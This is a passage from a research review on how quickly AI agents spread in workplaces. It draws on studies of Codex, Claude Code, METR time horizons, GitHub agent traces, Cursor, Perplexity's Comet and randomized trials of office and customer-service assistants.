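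Most of this saving comes from not checking the first step, which takes as long to check as to do. Skipping that check is safe only if a mistake in the first step shows up in the final output. The theory also assumes that a failed attempt wastes time but does no other harm. That is reasonable for drafting a report, but an agent that issues refunds could pay several wrong customers before it pays the right one.

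The order of the steps also matters. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the steps it does well alternate with those it does badly, doing everything by hand is cheapest, at a cost of 28. If the two steps it does well are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total cost falls to about 24.

Missing access can break a chain of steps just as a difficult step can. Suppose an agent can read the shop's complaints and edit its code but can't open the payment records it needs in between. Somebody has to fetch them, which splits one long chain into two short ones. A connector to the records would be worth more than the fetching time it saves, because it would also join the two chains.

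Better models can have sudden effects for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, a company uses no AI until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. It then uses AI for one step, and at about 0.92 it uses AI for two steps in a row. Between those points, the benefit from each further improvement shrinks, then it jumps when the company reorganises the work. This is a problem for the threshold version of the integration claim, in which capability matters little once an agent is good enough to use. An agent may be good enough for one step long before it is good enough for five in a row, so capability can later determine again how fast use spreads.

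Demirer and colleagues tested the theory against records of the work tasks people use Claude for. Across US occupations, AI-performed steps came in runs averaging 1.45 steps, longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. Even so, more than half of the runs must have been a single step. With controls for the kind of work, a step was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the step beside it did. In 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order, AI did less of the work where the steps that suited it were more scattered. They found no clear effect of scattering in 872 occupations where a language model had ordered the steps.

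The researchers stress that these are associations, and the records come from conversations with a chatbot. Someone who used Claude for two neighbouring steps may have checked the first answer and pasted it back in for the second, in which case the steps were not chained.

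## Does the same agent spread at different speeds in different settings?

If workflow integration determines how fast agents spread, the same agent running the same model should spread faster in some settings than in others. OpenAI's records are relevant because the company supplies the same agent, Codex, to people with personal accounts, other organisations and its own staff. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, at first only for the terminal. It designed Codex for programming, but people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data.

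### Codex in three settings

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, looked at everyone who had used Codex or ChatGPT in the 28 days before 11 June 2026. They counted how many had used Codex and measured its share of *output tokens*, the small units of text that a model generates. They also recorded whether Codex users ran several agents at once and whether they used *skills*, which are saved instructions for a task, such as a team's rules for drawing charts.

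| | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once that week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

Codex's share of tokens is far above its share of users because the people who use it generate much more text. If eight of ten engineers use only ChatGPT and generate 10 units of text each, while the other two use only Codex and generate 300 each, then Codex has 20% of the users but produces 600 of the 680 units, or 88%. The real figures for engineers at OpenAI's customers are similar. The average engineer got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex generated 88.3% of all engineers' tokens.

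Tokens are a poor measure of work done, since an agent that retries a failed test five times generates more tokens than one that passes the first time. ChatGPT and Codex also overlap. About 22% of exchanges in ChatGPT involved an outside tool, compared with 60% in Codex, so some ChatGPT use is agent use.

Among people who used Codex, those with personal accounts and those with organisational accounts used it in much the same way. They were about equally likely to use skills and to run several agents at once. The two groups differed greatly in how likely they were to adopt Codex in the first place. Their use may look similar partly because the few people who take up Codex on a personal account are unusually keen.

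### How OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters caught up

In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already got more than half of their tokens from Codex, while the share in departments such as legal and recruiting was close to zero. The lawyers had the same employer, models and free access as the engineers, so something about their work or skills must have held them back.

One likely reason the same agent spreads at different speeds is that its model can be good at fixing payment code and poor at reviewing a contract. An engineer can also check the result by running tests, while a lawyer has to read it. Two people with the same model may therefore get quite different capability for their work, which complicates every comparison that treats the model as fixed.

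The share in these departments rose gradually to about 20% by early April, then reached 75% within a month. OpenAI was running a company-wide drive to adopt Codex at the time, with training sessions and regular feedback. Engineers had taken much longer to make the same shift.

The training may explain the jump, but it's hard to tell because OpenAI left no department out of the drive as a comparison, as Atkin and colleagues did with some football makers in Sialkot. Johnston and colleagues note that the tooling was improving too. Under the threshold version of the integration claim, use would also jump when an agent first became good enough for legal work. The speed does count against the idea that offices always need years to change their habits, at least when the employer is pushing hard and the tool is free.

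Over roughly the same period, the share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Most of the growth came from skills that users or their organisations wrote themselves and from plugins, which package skills with links to other software. Writing a skill is a small complementary investment. For example, a lawyer who writes down how her team checks a supplier contract spares her colleagues from explaining it to the agent each time. That could be one reason later departments moved faster than the engineers, although the study doesn't test it.

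### Would capability alone produce this pattern?

Johnston and colleagues reason that if adoption depended only on capability, people would use Codex in similar ways wherever the same model is available. They don't, so the researchers conclude that adoption also depends on context, meaning access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills, and ways of reviewing the agent's output.

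This is a sound argument against the view that only the model matters. But the threshold and joint versions of the integration claim also predict differences between settings, and they allow capability to matter a great deal. The three groups also differ in several other ways, some of which have little to do with workflow integration.

Many people with a personal account don't work with code, so their low adoption partly reflects what they want from AI. Comparing people in the same kind of job reduces this problem. The average engineer at a customer organisation got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, against more than 90% at OpenAI. For lawyers, the figures were 1.9% at customer organisations and roughly 75% at OpenAI after the April surge. The gap is about threefold for engineers and fortyfold for lawyers, so the setting seems to matter most for people the agent wasn't originally built for.

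People who choose to work at OpenAI probably like using AI more than most, which would widen both gaps. The records cover only OpenAI's products, and this would also widen the gaps because an engineer who works all day in a rival agent and asks ChatGPT one question counts as someone who doesn't use Codex.

The same agent does more for experts than for novices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each prompt set off about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. Novices reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and other users 5% to 7%. People who give up may not come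 back, so expertise could well affect how fast an agent spreads.

In that study, though, expertise means knowledge of the task, and coding experience mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. Lawyers elsewhere presumably know as much law as OpenAI's lawyers, so this kind of expertise can't explain much of the fortyfold gap. OpenAI's staff are also very familiar with AI, which might explain more of it. The expertise ratings need some caution too. Claude judged expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a user could look more expert just because the session went well.

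OpenAI sets no limit on how much its staff use AI. On 11 June its median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires several agents running at once. Few companies would pay for that much use without checking what they got for the money. Price probably affects how much people use an agent more than whether they adopt it, so the 99.8% token share is the figure least likely to hold at an ordinary firm.

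Price also makes it hard to isolate the effect of placement. OpenAI launched a Codex app for Mac when it opened access to free accounts and its low-cost Go plan, so new users might have come because Codex was on the desktop or because it cost little or nothing. The later launch of a Windows app would be a better test, since the study's chart of user growth marks no price change at that time. Researchers could compare Windows and Mac users before and after that launch.

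All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. OpenAI sells Codex and benefits if customers believe they would use it far more after reorganising their work. This is more of a concern for the interpretation than for the counts. OpenAI's staff also have reasons to use Codex that no customer shares. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not representative of a typical organisation, and they present it as an example of what use looks like when there are few obstacles.

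### Encouragement from Danish employers

The best evidence so far from ordinary workplaces concerns chatbots. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Anyone could open ChatGPT in a browser, so the tool was much the same everywhere, but employers responded to it differently.

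| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily chatbot use was 7% among workers whose employers did nothing, 18% among those who were only encouraged to use chatbots, and 28% among those who also got a company chatbot and training. Encouragement costs almost nothing, yet workers who got only encouragement were more likely to use a chatbot than those who got only a company chatbot or only training. Many workers may have wanted to know that they were allowed to use one.

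Humlum and Vestergaard call these estimates descriptive. Employers may encourage chatbots partly because many of their staff already use them. The researchers did rule out some simpler explanations. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. The pattern also held when they compared workers with similar tasks and when they used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy.

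An earlier experiment by the same economists suggests that convincing people a tool is useful isn't enough to get them to use it. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) told workers what experts thought of ChatGPT's potential in their jobs. The workers came to see more of what Rogers calls relative advantage, and what they planned to do changed, but the information had little effect on whether they went on to use ChatGPT. Employer restrictions and the need for training often held them back.

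These findings may not fully apply to agents. A chatbot needs only a browser and perhaps the boss's approval, but an agent also needs access to files and other programs. Employers could therefore have even more influence over the use of agents, but encouragement alone might achieve less because it doesn't provide that access.

High adoption also had little visible effect on pay or hours. The 2026 study ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings and recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, even where employers encouraged chatbot use and invested in it. Workers did report new tasks, and about 26% of the AI-related ones consisted of fitting chatbots into the workplace. One would expect this kind of complementary investment early in a productivity J-curve.

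### How long people let Claude Code work

Adoption figures don't measure how much people trust an agent once they have it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this through the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

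Autonomy rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended purely on capability, it would have jumped with each new model. The company suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

A jump in capability could easily produce a gradual rise in turn length, because users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and they need time to find out what it can do. The smooth curve is decent evidence that something besides the model was involved, but it doesn't show how much.

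The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February, which made the user base more varied, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the earlier rise harder to interpret, because a change in users or projects could also have lengthened the longest turns before Christmas.

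Approval habits are more direct evidence of trust. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems.

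Some of that difference may come from which users stay. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to separate the effect of learning from the effect of who stays.

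When Claude Code stopped itself, 12% of the stops were because it lacked credentials or access it needed, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Better integration, through better access and broader permissions, could prevent many of those stops. The most common reason, at 35%, was to let the user choose between possible approaches, which a connector would not help with.

### METR's time horizons

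Anthropic concludes that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, a gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy people give it. Testing that conclusion requires a measure of how much autonomy models could handle.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the measure people cite most often in this debate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do most of its test tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours.

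The latest time horizons are much longer than those Anthropic had in February. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

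The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

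When Anthropic did its study, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours of human work, while the 99.9th percentile Claude Code turn had come down to about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two numbers directly, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and the turn length is the time the agent ran. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If Claude Code works six times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers a little over four hours of human work, and most of the apparent sevenfold gap between what the model could do and what people used it for disappears.

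The two measures can move in opposite directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That model arrived early in 2026, while the longest turns in Claude Code were getting shorter. A better model may finish sooner, so shorter turns don't necessarily mean that users trust it less.

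### How large is the deployment overhang?

OpenAI's records allow a better comparison, because Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task that people gave Codex. This is closer to the unit METR uses. The share of Codex users with personal accounts who requested at least one task of more than eight hours in a month rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Within months of the first models that could complete tasks of about that length half the time, a quarter of these users had tried one. These figures count requests whether or not Codex succeeded, and one request a month is enough for a user to be included. Even so, they suggest that many users test the models' limits, and that any overhang comes more from how rarely they hand over long tasks than from never trying them.

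A 50% chance of success is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. When METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who can't tell in advance which kind of task she has has good reason to keep checking the agent's work. METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score.

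Results from real work are consistent with this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on benchmarks with data on how well AI does real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam derived the benchmark-based horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. A gap that size would still mean that agents have much less unused autonomy than the benchmarks imply.

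Companies that sell agents have a reason to prefer the larger estimate. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. If they are right, customers could get more from their current agents by using them differently. But customers have good reason to hold back if agents are too unreliable for the work.

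An employer could give an agent more freedom and check whether the results hold up. If they do, there was an overhang, meaning the agent could already handle more freedom than it had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits an overhang, but Anthropic also released better models during those months, and a better model needs less supervision. To measure the overhang, a company would need some staff to supervise the agent less while others supervised it as before, with everyone using the same model.

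## How fast have agents spread in terminals, code editors and browsers?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's records cover only their own products. Researchers can get a wider view of coding agents from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, where programmers develop a lot of software in public and agents from many companies leave traces. Browser agents leave no such traces, so researchers depend mostly on data from the companies that sell them.

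### Traces on GitHub

Programmers save their work on GitHub in *commits*, which are batches of related changes. They often make commits on a *branch*, a separate line of work, and then open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version.

An agent can leave a mark at each of these points. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for four kinds:

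- *Files.* Many projects contain standing instructions for an agent, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session.
- *Authors.* Claude Code lists itself as a co-author of its commits unless somebody turns this off.
- *Branch names.* Copilot, GitHub's own assistant, gives its branches names that begin with "copilot/".
- *Labels.* Some pull requests carry an agent's name as a label.

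The researchers wrote detection rules for 63 agents and checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand. They judged at most 1% to be clear mistakes, so a trace that the rules detect is good evidence that somebody used an agent.

They applied the rules to 128,018 active public projects with at least ten stars (a kind of bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. On 21 February 2026, 15,467 of these projects contained agent files or had a rule keeping such files out of the public copy. Another 12,951 had no agent files but had commits or pull requests with an agent's mark. Together, these two groups make up 22.2% of the sample, which is the low estimate.

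The high estimate allows for programmers who hide their agents. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had a visible agent commit. If the same is true of projects without agent files, the 12,951 are only 61% of the real number:

12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

Adding the 15,467 brings the total to 28.7%, which Robbes and colleagues call a very rough approximation. It could be too high, because some projects with agent files probably tried an agent briefly and dropped it, so they have no hidden agent commits.

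### Established and new projects

The same researchers repeated the count in April 2026 for *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). They also examined 12,794 projects started since the end of August 2025.

| | Established projects, February 2026 | Established projects, April 2026 | New projects, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent files | 12.1% | 14.7% | 60.0% |
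| Any trace (low estimate) | 22.2% | 26.5% | 71.8% |
| High estimate | 28.7% | 32.9% | 76.2% |

The low estimate for established projects rose by about four percentage points in six weeks. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites the team's 2025 estimate of 15 to 20% adoption.

The figure for new projects probably overstates how common agents are. To be included, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is easier with an agent. Suppose half of 2,000 new projects use agents, and 30% of those qualify but only 10% of the others do. The sample would then contain 300 projects with agents and 100 without, so 75% of it would use agents. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour projects with agents. Many of the new projects are also tools for building or running AI agents, and their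 developers are unusually likely to use one.

Even a bias of that size would leave new projects well ahead of established ones. As with factories and electric motors, starting fresh may be easier than rebuilding. A new project has no review habits or half-documented code for an agent to fit around. But people who start projects in 2026 may also be keener on AI, and the GitHub data can't separate the two explanations.

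New projects also use agents more heavily. Among those with agent files, 41% had traces of an agent in more than a fifth of their commits since adoption, compared with 21% of established projects. The numbers are much smaller across GitHub as a whole, where METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of all commits at about 4% in February.

### What the traces miss

Some agents don't sign their commits, and some programmers turn the signature off or prefer to commit the agent's work themselves. Unmarked agent work appears to be common in the April data. The median commit with no agent's mark added 10 lines in established projects but 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people writing by hand suddenly tripled the size of their commits, and suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked ones.

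The count also leaves out private code, which includes most of what companies write. Robbes and colleagues think companies use agents more than open-source programmers do, because employers often pay for them. But the count can also overstate continued use, because one signed commit makes a project an adopter even if nobody there ever used an agent again. The figures are therefore a better measure of how many projects have tried agents than of how many rely on them.

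### When growth sped up

Robbes and colleagues dated each project's adoption by its first trace of agent use. They found hardly any adoption in 2024. Growth picked up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again from mid-May, as several other companies released agents. It slowed between September and December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. The researchers connect this rise with better models from late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5. Using OpenAI's records, Johnston and colleagues report that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

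So growth sped up twice after companies released new products and once after they released better models, which roughly fits the joint version of the integration claim. But dates alone are weak evidence, because companies often launch products and models together, and some programmers try new tools over the Christmas holidays.

Individual organisations could adopt agents much faster than average. All 48 of ioBroker's projects adopted an agent almost overnight, while only 2% of HashiCorp's 132 projects had agent files in February. Both had access to the same agents, so a decision by the people in charge probably explains more of the difference than the models do.

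Claude Code's growth, however, suggests that the best-integrated agent does not always spread fastest. Copilot is part of GitHub, which hosts all these projects, while Claude Code started as a terminal program that people had to install. In February Copilot was the most common agent in established projects. By April Claude Code had overtaken it there, and in new projects Claude Code was three times as common as Copilot. Claude Code may be easier to detect because it signs its commits by default, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a threefold gap.

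### A new default in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, added an agent in November 2024 and, according to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*, made it the default mode in February 2025. The economist Suproteem Sarkar used this change to study how agents affect the amount of code organisations produce.

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes a study in which Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that did not. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the second group's change from the first group's change over the same period. Weekly code merges rose by 39% after the agent became the default.

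The 39% includes more than the effect of the default. One group had Cursor and the other didn't, so the estimate also includes the effect of the agent itself and of anything else Cursor changed at the time, such as the web search it announced along with the new default. To isolate the default, Cursor would have had to keep the agent optional for some customers. The comparison group was also small, at eight organisations, and merges measure output rather than adoption. The result shows that an agent in an editor can be worth having, but not how much faster the default made it spread.

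LeadDev reports that nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent were requests to write code, though experienced programmers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation.

### The same editor with better models

A later study by Sarkar and Cursor comes closer to keeping the setting constant while the model changes. It covers developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, during which Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that average weekly messages per user grew by 44%.

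At first developers mostly gave the better models more work of the same difficulty. After four to six weeks they began to hand over harder tasks. Over the whole period, simple requests grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that it took time for developers to discover what the models could do and for companies to adjust their routines. A similar delay could help explain why autonomy in Claude Code rose smoothly.

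This is a before-and-after comparison, and Cursor presumably kept improving its editor during those months, so better models can't account for the whole 44%. The 44% also can't be compared with Sarkar's earlier 39% to see whether models or defaults matter more, because it measures messages per user, while Sarkar's figure measures merged code per organisation.

Growth in average use may also come from a small group. According to Cursor's *Insights Lab*, the most engaged 10% of users account for nearly two thirds of all tokens.

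### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra code reaches users in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete assigned tasks on their own. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

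Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with autonomous agents. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues propose is that people still have to review code, combine it and decide when it is ready. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace this human effort with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort to match. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

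Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Raising C to 2.8, which is an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%, unless H also grew.

Slow review affects what agents achieve, and it can also limit how much programmers use them long after everyone has adopted one. A programmer whose colleagues are already behind on reviewing her changes gains little by giving the agent more work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* also tracks four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

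The study is observational, and developers may adopt an agent just as they are about to start a burst of work. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also found that the size of the effects followed the timing of major model launches, which is further evidence that capability matters.

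### Comet's staged release

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released a browser called Comet in July 2025. Its agent can send emails, edit documents and buy things on websites. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of queries from 9 July to 22 October. Five of its six authors worked for Perplexity and the other was at Harvard.

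Perplexity released Comet in stages. Subscribers paying $200 a month and some people from a waiting list got access on 9 July, and Perplexity began opening it to those paying $20 a month on 13 August. University students got access in September, and everyone else on 2 October. The study defines an adopter as anyone who made at least one request in which the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application through a connector or similar link.

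| Access from | Share of Comet users | Share of agent adopters | Share of agent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| 13 August | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| 2 October | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

About 60% of adopters first used the agent in the last three weeks of the fifteen-week study, after Comet's general release. The release increased the number of adopters mainly because more people had the browser. People who got access in October made up 67% of Comet users but only 54% of adopters, so they were less likely than earlier users to try the agent.

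### Early access and enthusiasm

People who got access in July were about twice as likely to use the agent as people who got access in October, and on average made nine times as many agent queries. Yang and colleagues caution that Perplexity's release plan determined who the early users were. People who pay $200 a month for an AI product, or who join a waiting list for one, are probably keener to use it than people who wait until it is free.

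The July group also had more time to use Comet, up to 106 days of the study compared with at most 21 for the October group. If everyone had made queries at the same steady rate, the July group would still have made about five times as many per person as the October group.

Longer access could even explain the whole difference in use among adopters. Dividing each group's share of queries by its share of adopters shows that the average July adopter made about four times as many queries as the average October adopter, but had up to five times as long to make them. On that rough calculation, July adopters used the agent no more often per day. Enthusiasm may still have had an effect, because October adopters may have been in an early burst of curiosity that later faded, and not everyone in either group started on the first possible day. Perplexity could better separate the effects of time and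 enthusiasm by comparing each group's first three weeks, or by giving early access at random.

Comet is also an awkward test of whether agents spread faster when they are built into tools people already use, because people had to install a new browser to get it. Usage counts from Chrome, Edge or Safari would be more informative, because their users would not have chosen their browser to get an agent.

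The study also describes an early product. On 23 October Perplexity began releasing an updated agent that could work across several tabs and, by the company's measure, performed 23% better. By June 2026 its agents could do much longer jobs. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions in Perplexity's search product with sessions in its Computer agent that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search, and the estimated time to finish a task fell from 269 minutes to 36. If those estimates are roughly right, people now have much more to gain from a general-purpose agent than Comet's first users did.

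### How code differs from websites

A coding agent edits text files that the programmer controls. It can run the tests and try again when they fail, and the programmer can reverse any commit. Programmers reject or replace a lot of what agents write. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses, only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into users' commits. That record would be unacceptable for an agent that books flights, but unwanted code does little harm if somebody notices it in time.

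On the web, mistakes can be harder to catch and to reverse. There is usually no automatic test for whether an agent chose the right hotel, and the user can't take back a message once someone has read it. Comet's users seem to have chosen their tasks accordingly. The most common were help with course exercises, summarising research, editing documents and searching for products, while making a purchase was not among the top ten.

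Browser agents also depend on websites that other companies control. Google's document tools, email services, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon together accounted for 43% of Comet's agent queries, and LinkedIn alone for 93% of those about professional networking. If LinkedIn blocked agents, it could end nearly all of that use in a day, however good the model was. It could instead offer a connector, which would make agents more reliable than they are when clicking through pages. LinkedIn would make that decision knowing that it may lose advertising revenue when agents visit in place of people. A programmer needs no website's permission to use an agent on her own project, and she avoids some of the security risks of sending an agent to strangers' pages.

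### Placement or better models?

Coding has a large lead, as the gap between engineers and lawyers at OpenAI's customers showed. Some of that lead must come from workflow integration. A terminal gives an agent a project's files, tests and history as text in one place, so nobody has to build a connector for each. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an industry finding that engineering organisations with the biggest productivity gains from agents most often credit redesigned workflows. This finding is self-reported and concerns gains after adoption, but it fits the pattern of complementary investment.

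Placement in a familiar program can't fully explain how fast coding agents have spread, because browsers are familiar too. Most office workers have a browser open all day, already logged in to their email and documents. If familiar placement were enough, browser agents should spread about as fast as coding agents once companies put them in browsers people already use.

Models are also better at code, partly for the same reason that code suits agents, which is that tests can check it automatically. A developer can train a model on huge numbers of programming problems and grade its answers by running tests, which isn't possible for an email negotiation. Tests later make the model's mistakes easier for programmers to catch. Because tests contribute to both capability and integration, there is no obviously right way to divide coding's lead between the two.

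Comparing OpenAI's staff partly avoids this problem, because the engineers were months ahead of the lawyers even though both had the same access to Codex. The remaining explanations are that the models are better at code, that code is easy to test, and that engineers are used to such tools. The first two probably account for most of coding's lead in general, but the lawyers caught up quickly during the training drive, which suggests that habit had also held them back.

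## What do randomized experiments show about AI built into familiar tools?

Several companies have run experiments that assign an AI tool at random, so keener people are no more likely than others to get it. Most took place in 2023 and 2024, with assistants that suggested or summarised text and could do far less than the agents of late 2026. They are still good evidence of how people respond when AI appears in a program they already have open.

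### How often people use an assistant they are given

The largest of these experiments tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences and gave some out at random. About half the workers received one, and nobody had to use it.

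More than 90% of the workers with a licence tried Copilot in six months. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% when they first got access, then settled at about 37% in the final two months. The average worker used it in 41% of weeks, counting any week with at least one use.

Use varied widely between firms. The average worker used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. The firm a person worked for explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 11.8% and industry explained less than 5%. Every firm had the same assistant in the same programs, so its placement can't account for these differences. Training and management are likely reasons, given what Danish employers achieved with encouragement, but Dillon and colleagues had no data on either.

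Alibaba made its assistant even easier to use, and most of its customer service staff still ignored it most of the time. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial in early 2024 with 5,940 staff with less than a year in the job. About half of them got a box in their usual chat window that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

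Staff with the assistant used its suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. Nearly 18% of them never used one, and 6% used one in every chat. Daily use rose over the four weeks, so a longer trial might have found more.

The friction term in the formula for when a task is worth handing over was close to zero here, but the suggestions were probably often not worth the time it took to read them. Staff with more experience or better customer ratings used them less, as did those handling more chats at once. That caution was reasonable for the best performers, because among the fifth of staff with the highest earlier ratings, the assistant lowered customer ratings and more customers came back with the same problem.

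The count leaves out anyone who read a suggestion and then typed their own reply. This may not matter much, since Ni and colleagues found no significant change in the performance of staff who never sent a suggestion.

In August 2024 Alibaba tested a system closer to an agent, which handled whole chats while a worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of chats were standard enough for the system to handle. In those chats, service was faster but customers gave substantially lower ratings. The system's capability therefore limited how much it could be used, and no improvement to the chat window could have changed that.

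The day after this trial ended, Alibaba gave the system to all its customer service workers, who numbered about 38,000 in 2024, although it could handle only a small share of their chats.

### Less email, the same meetings

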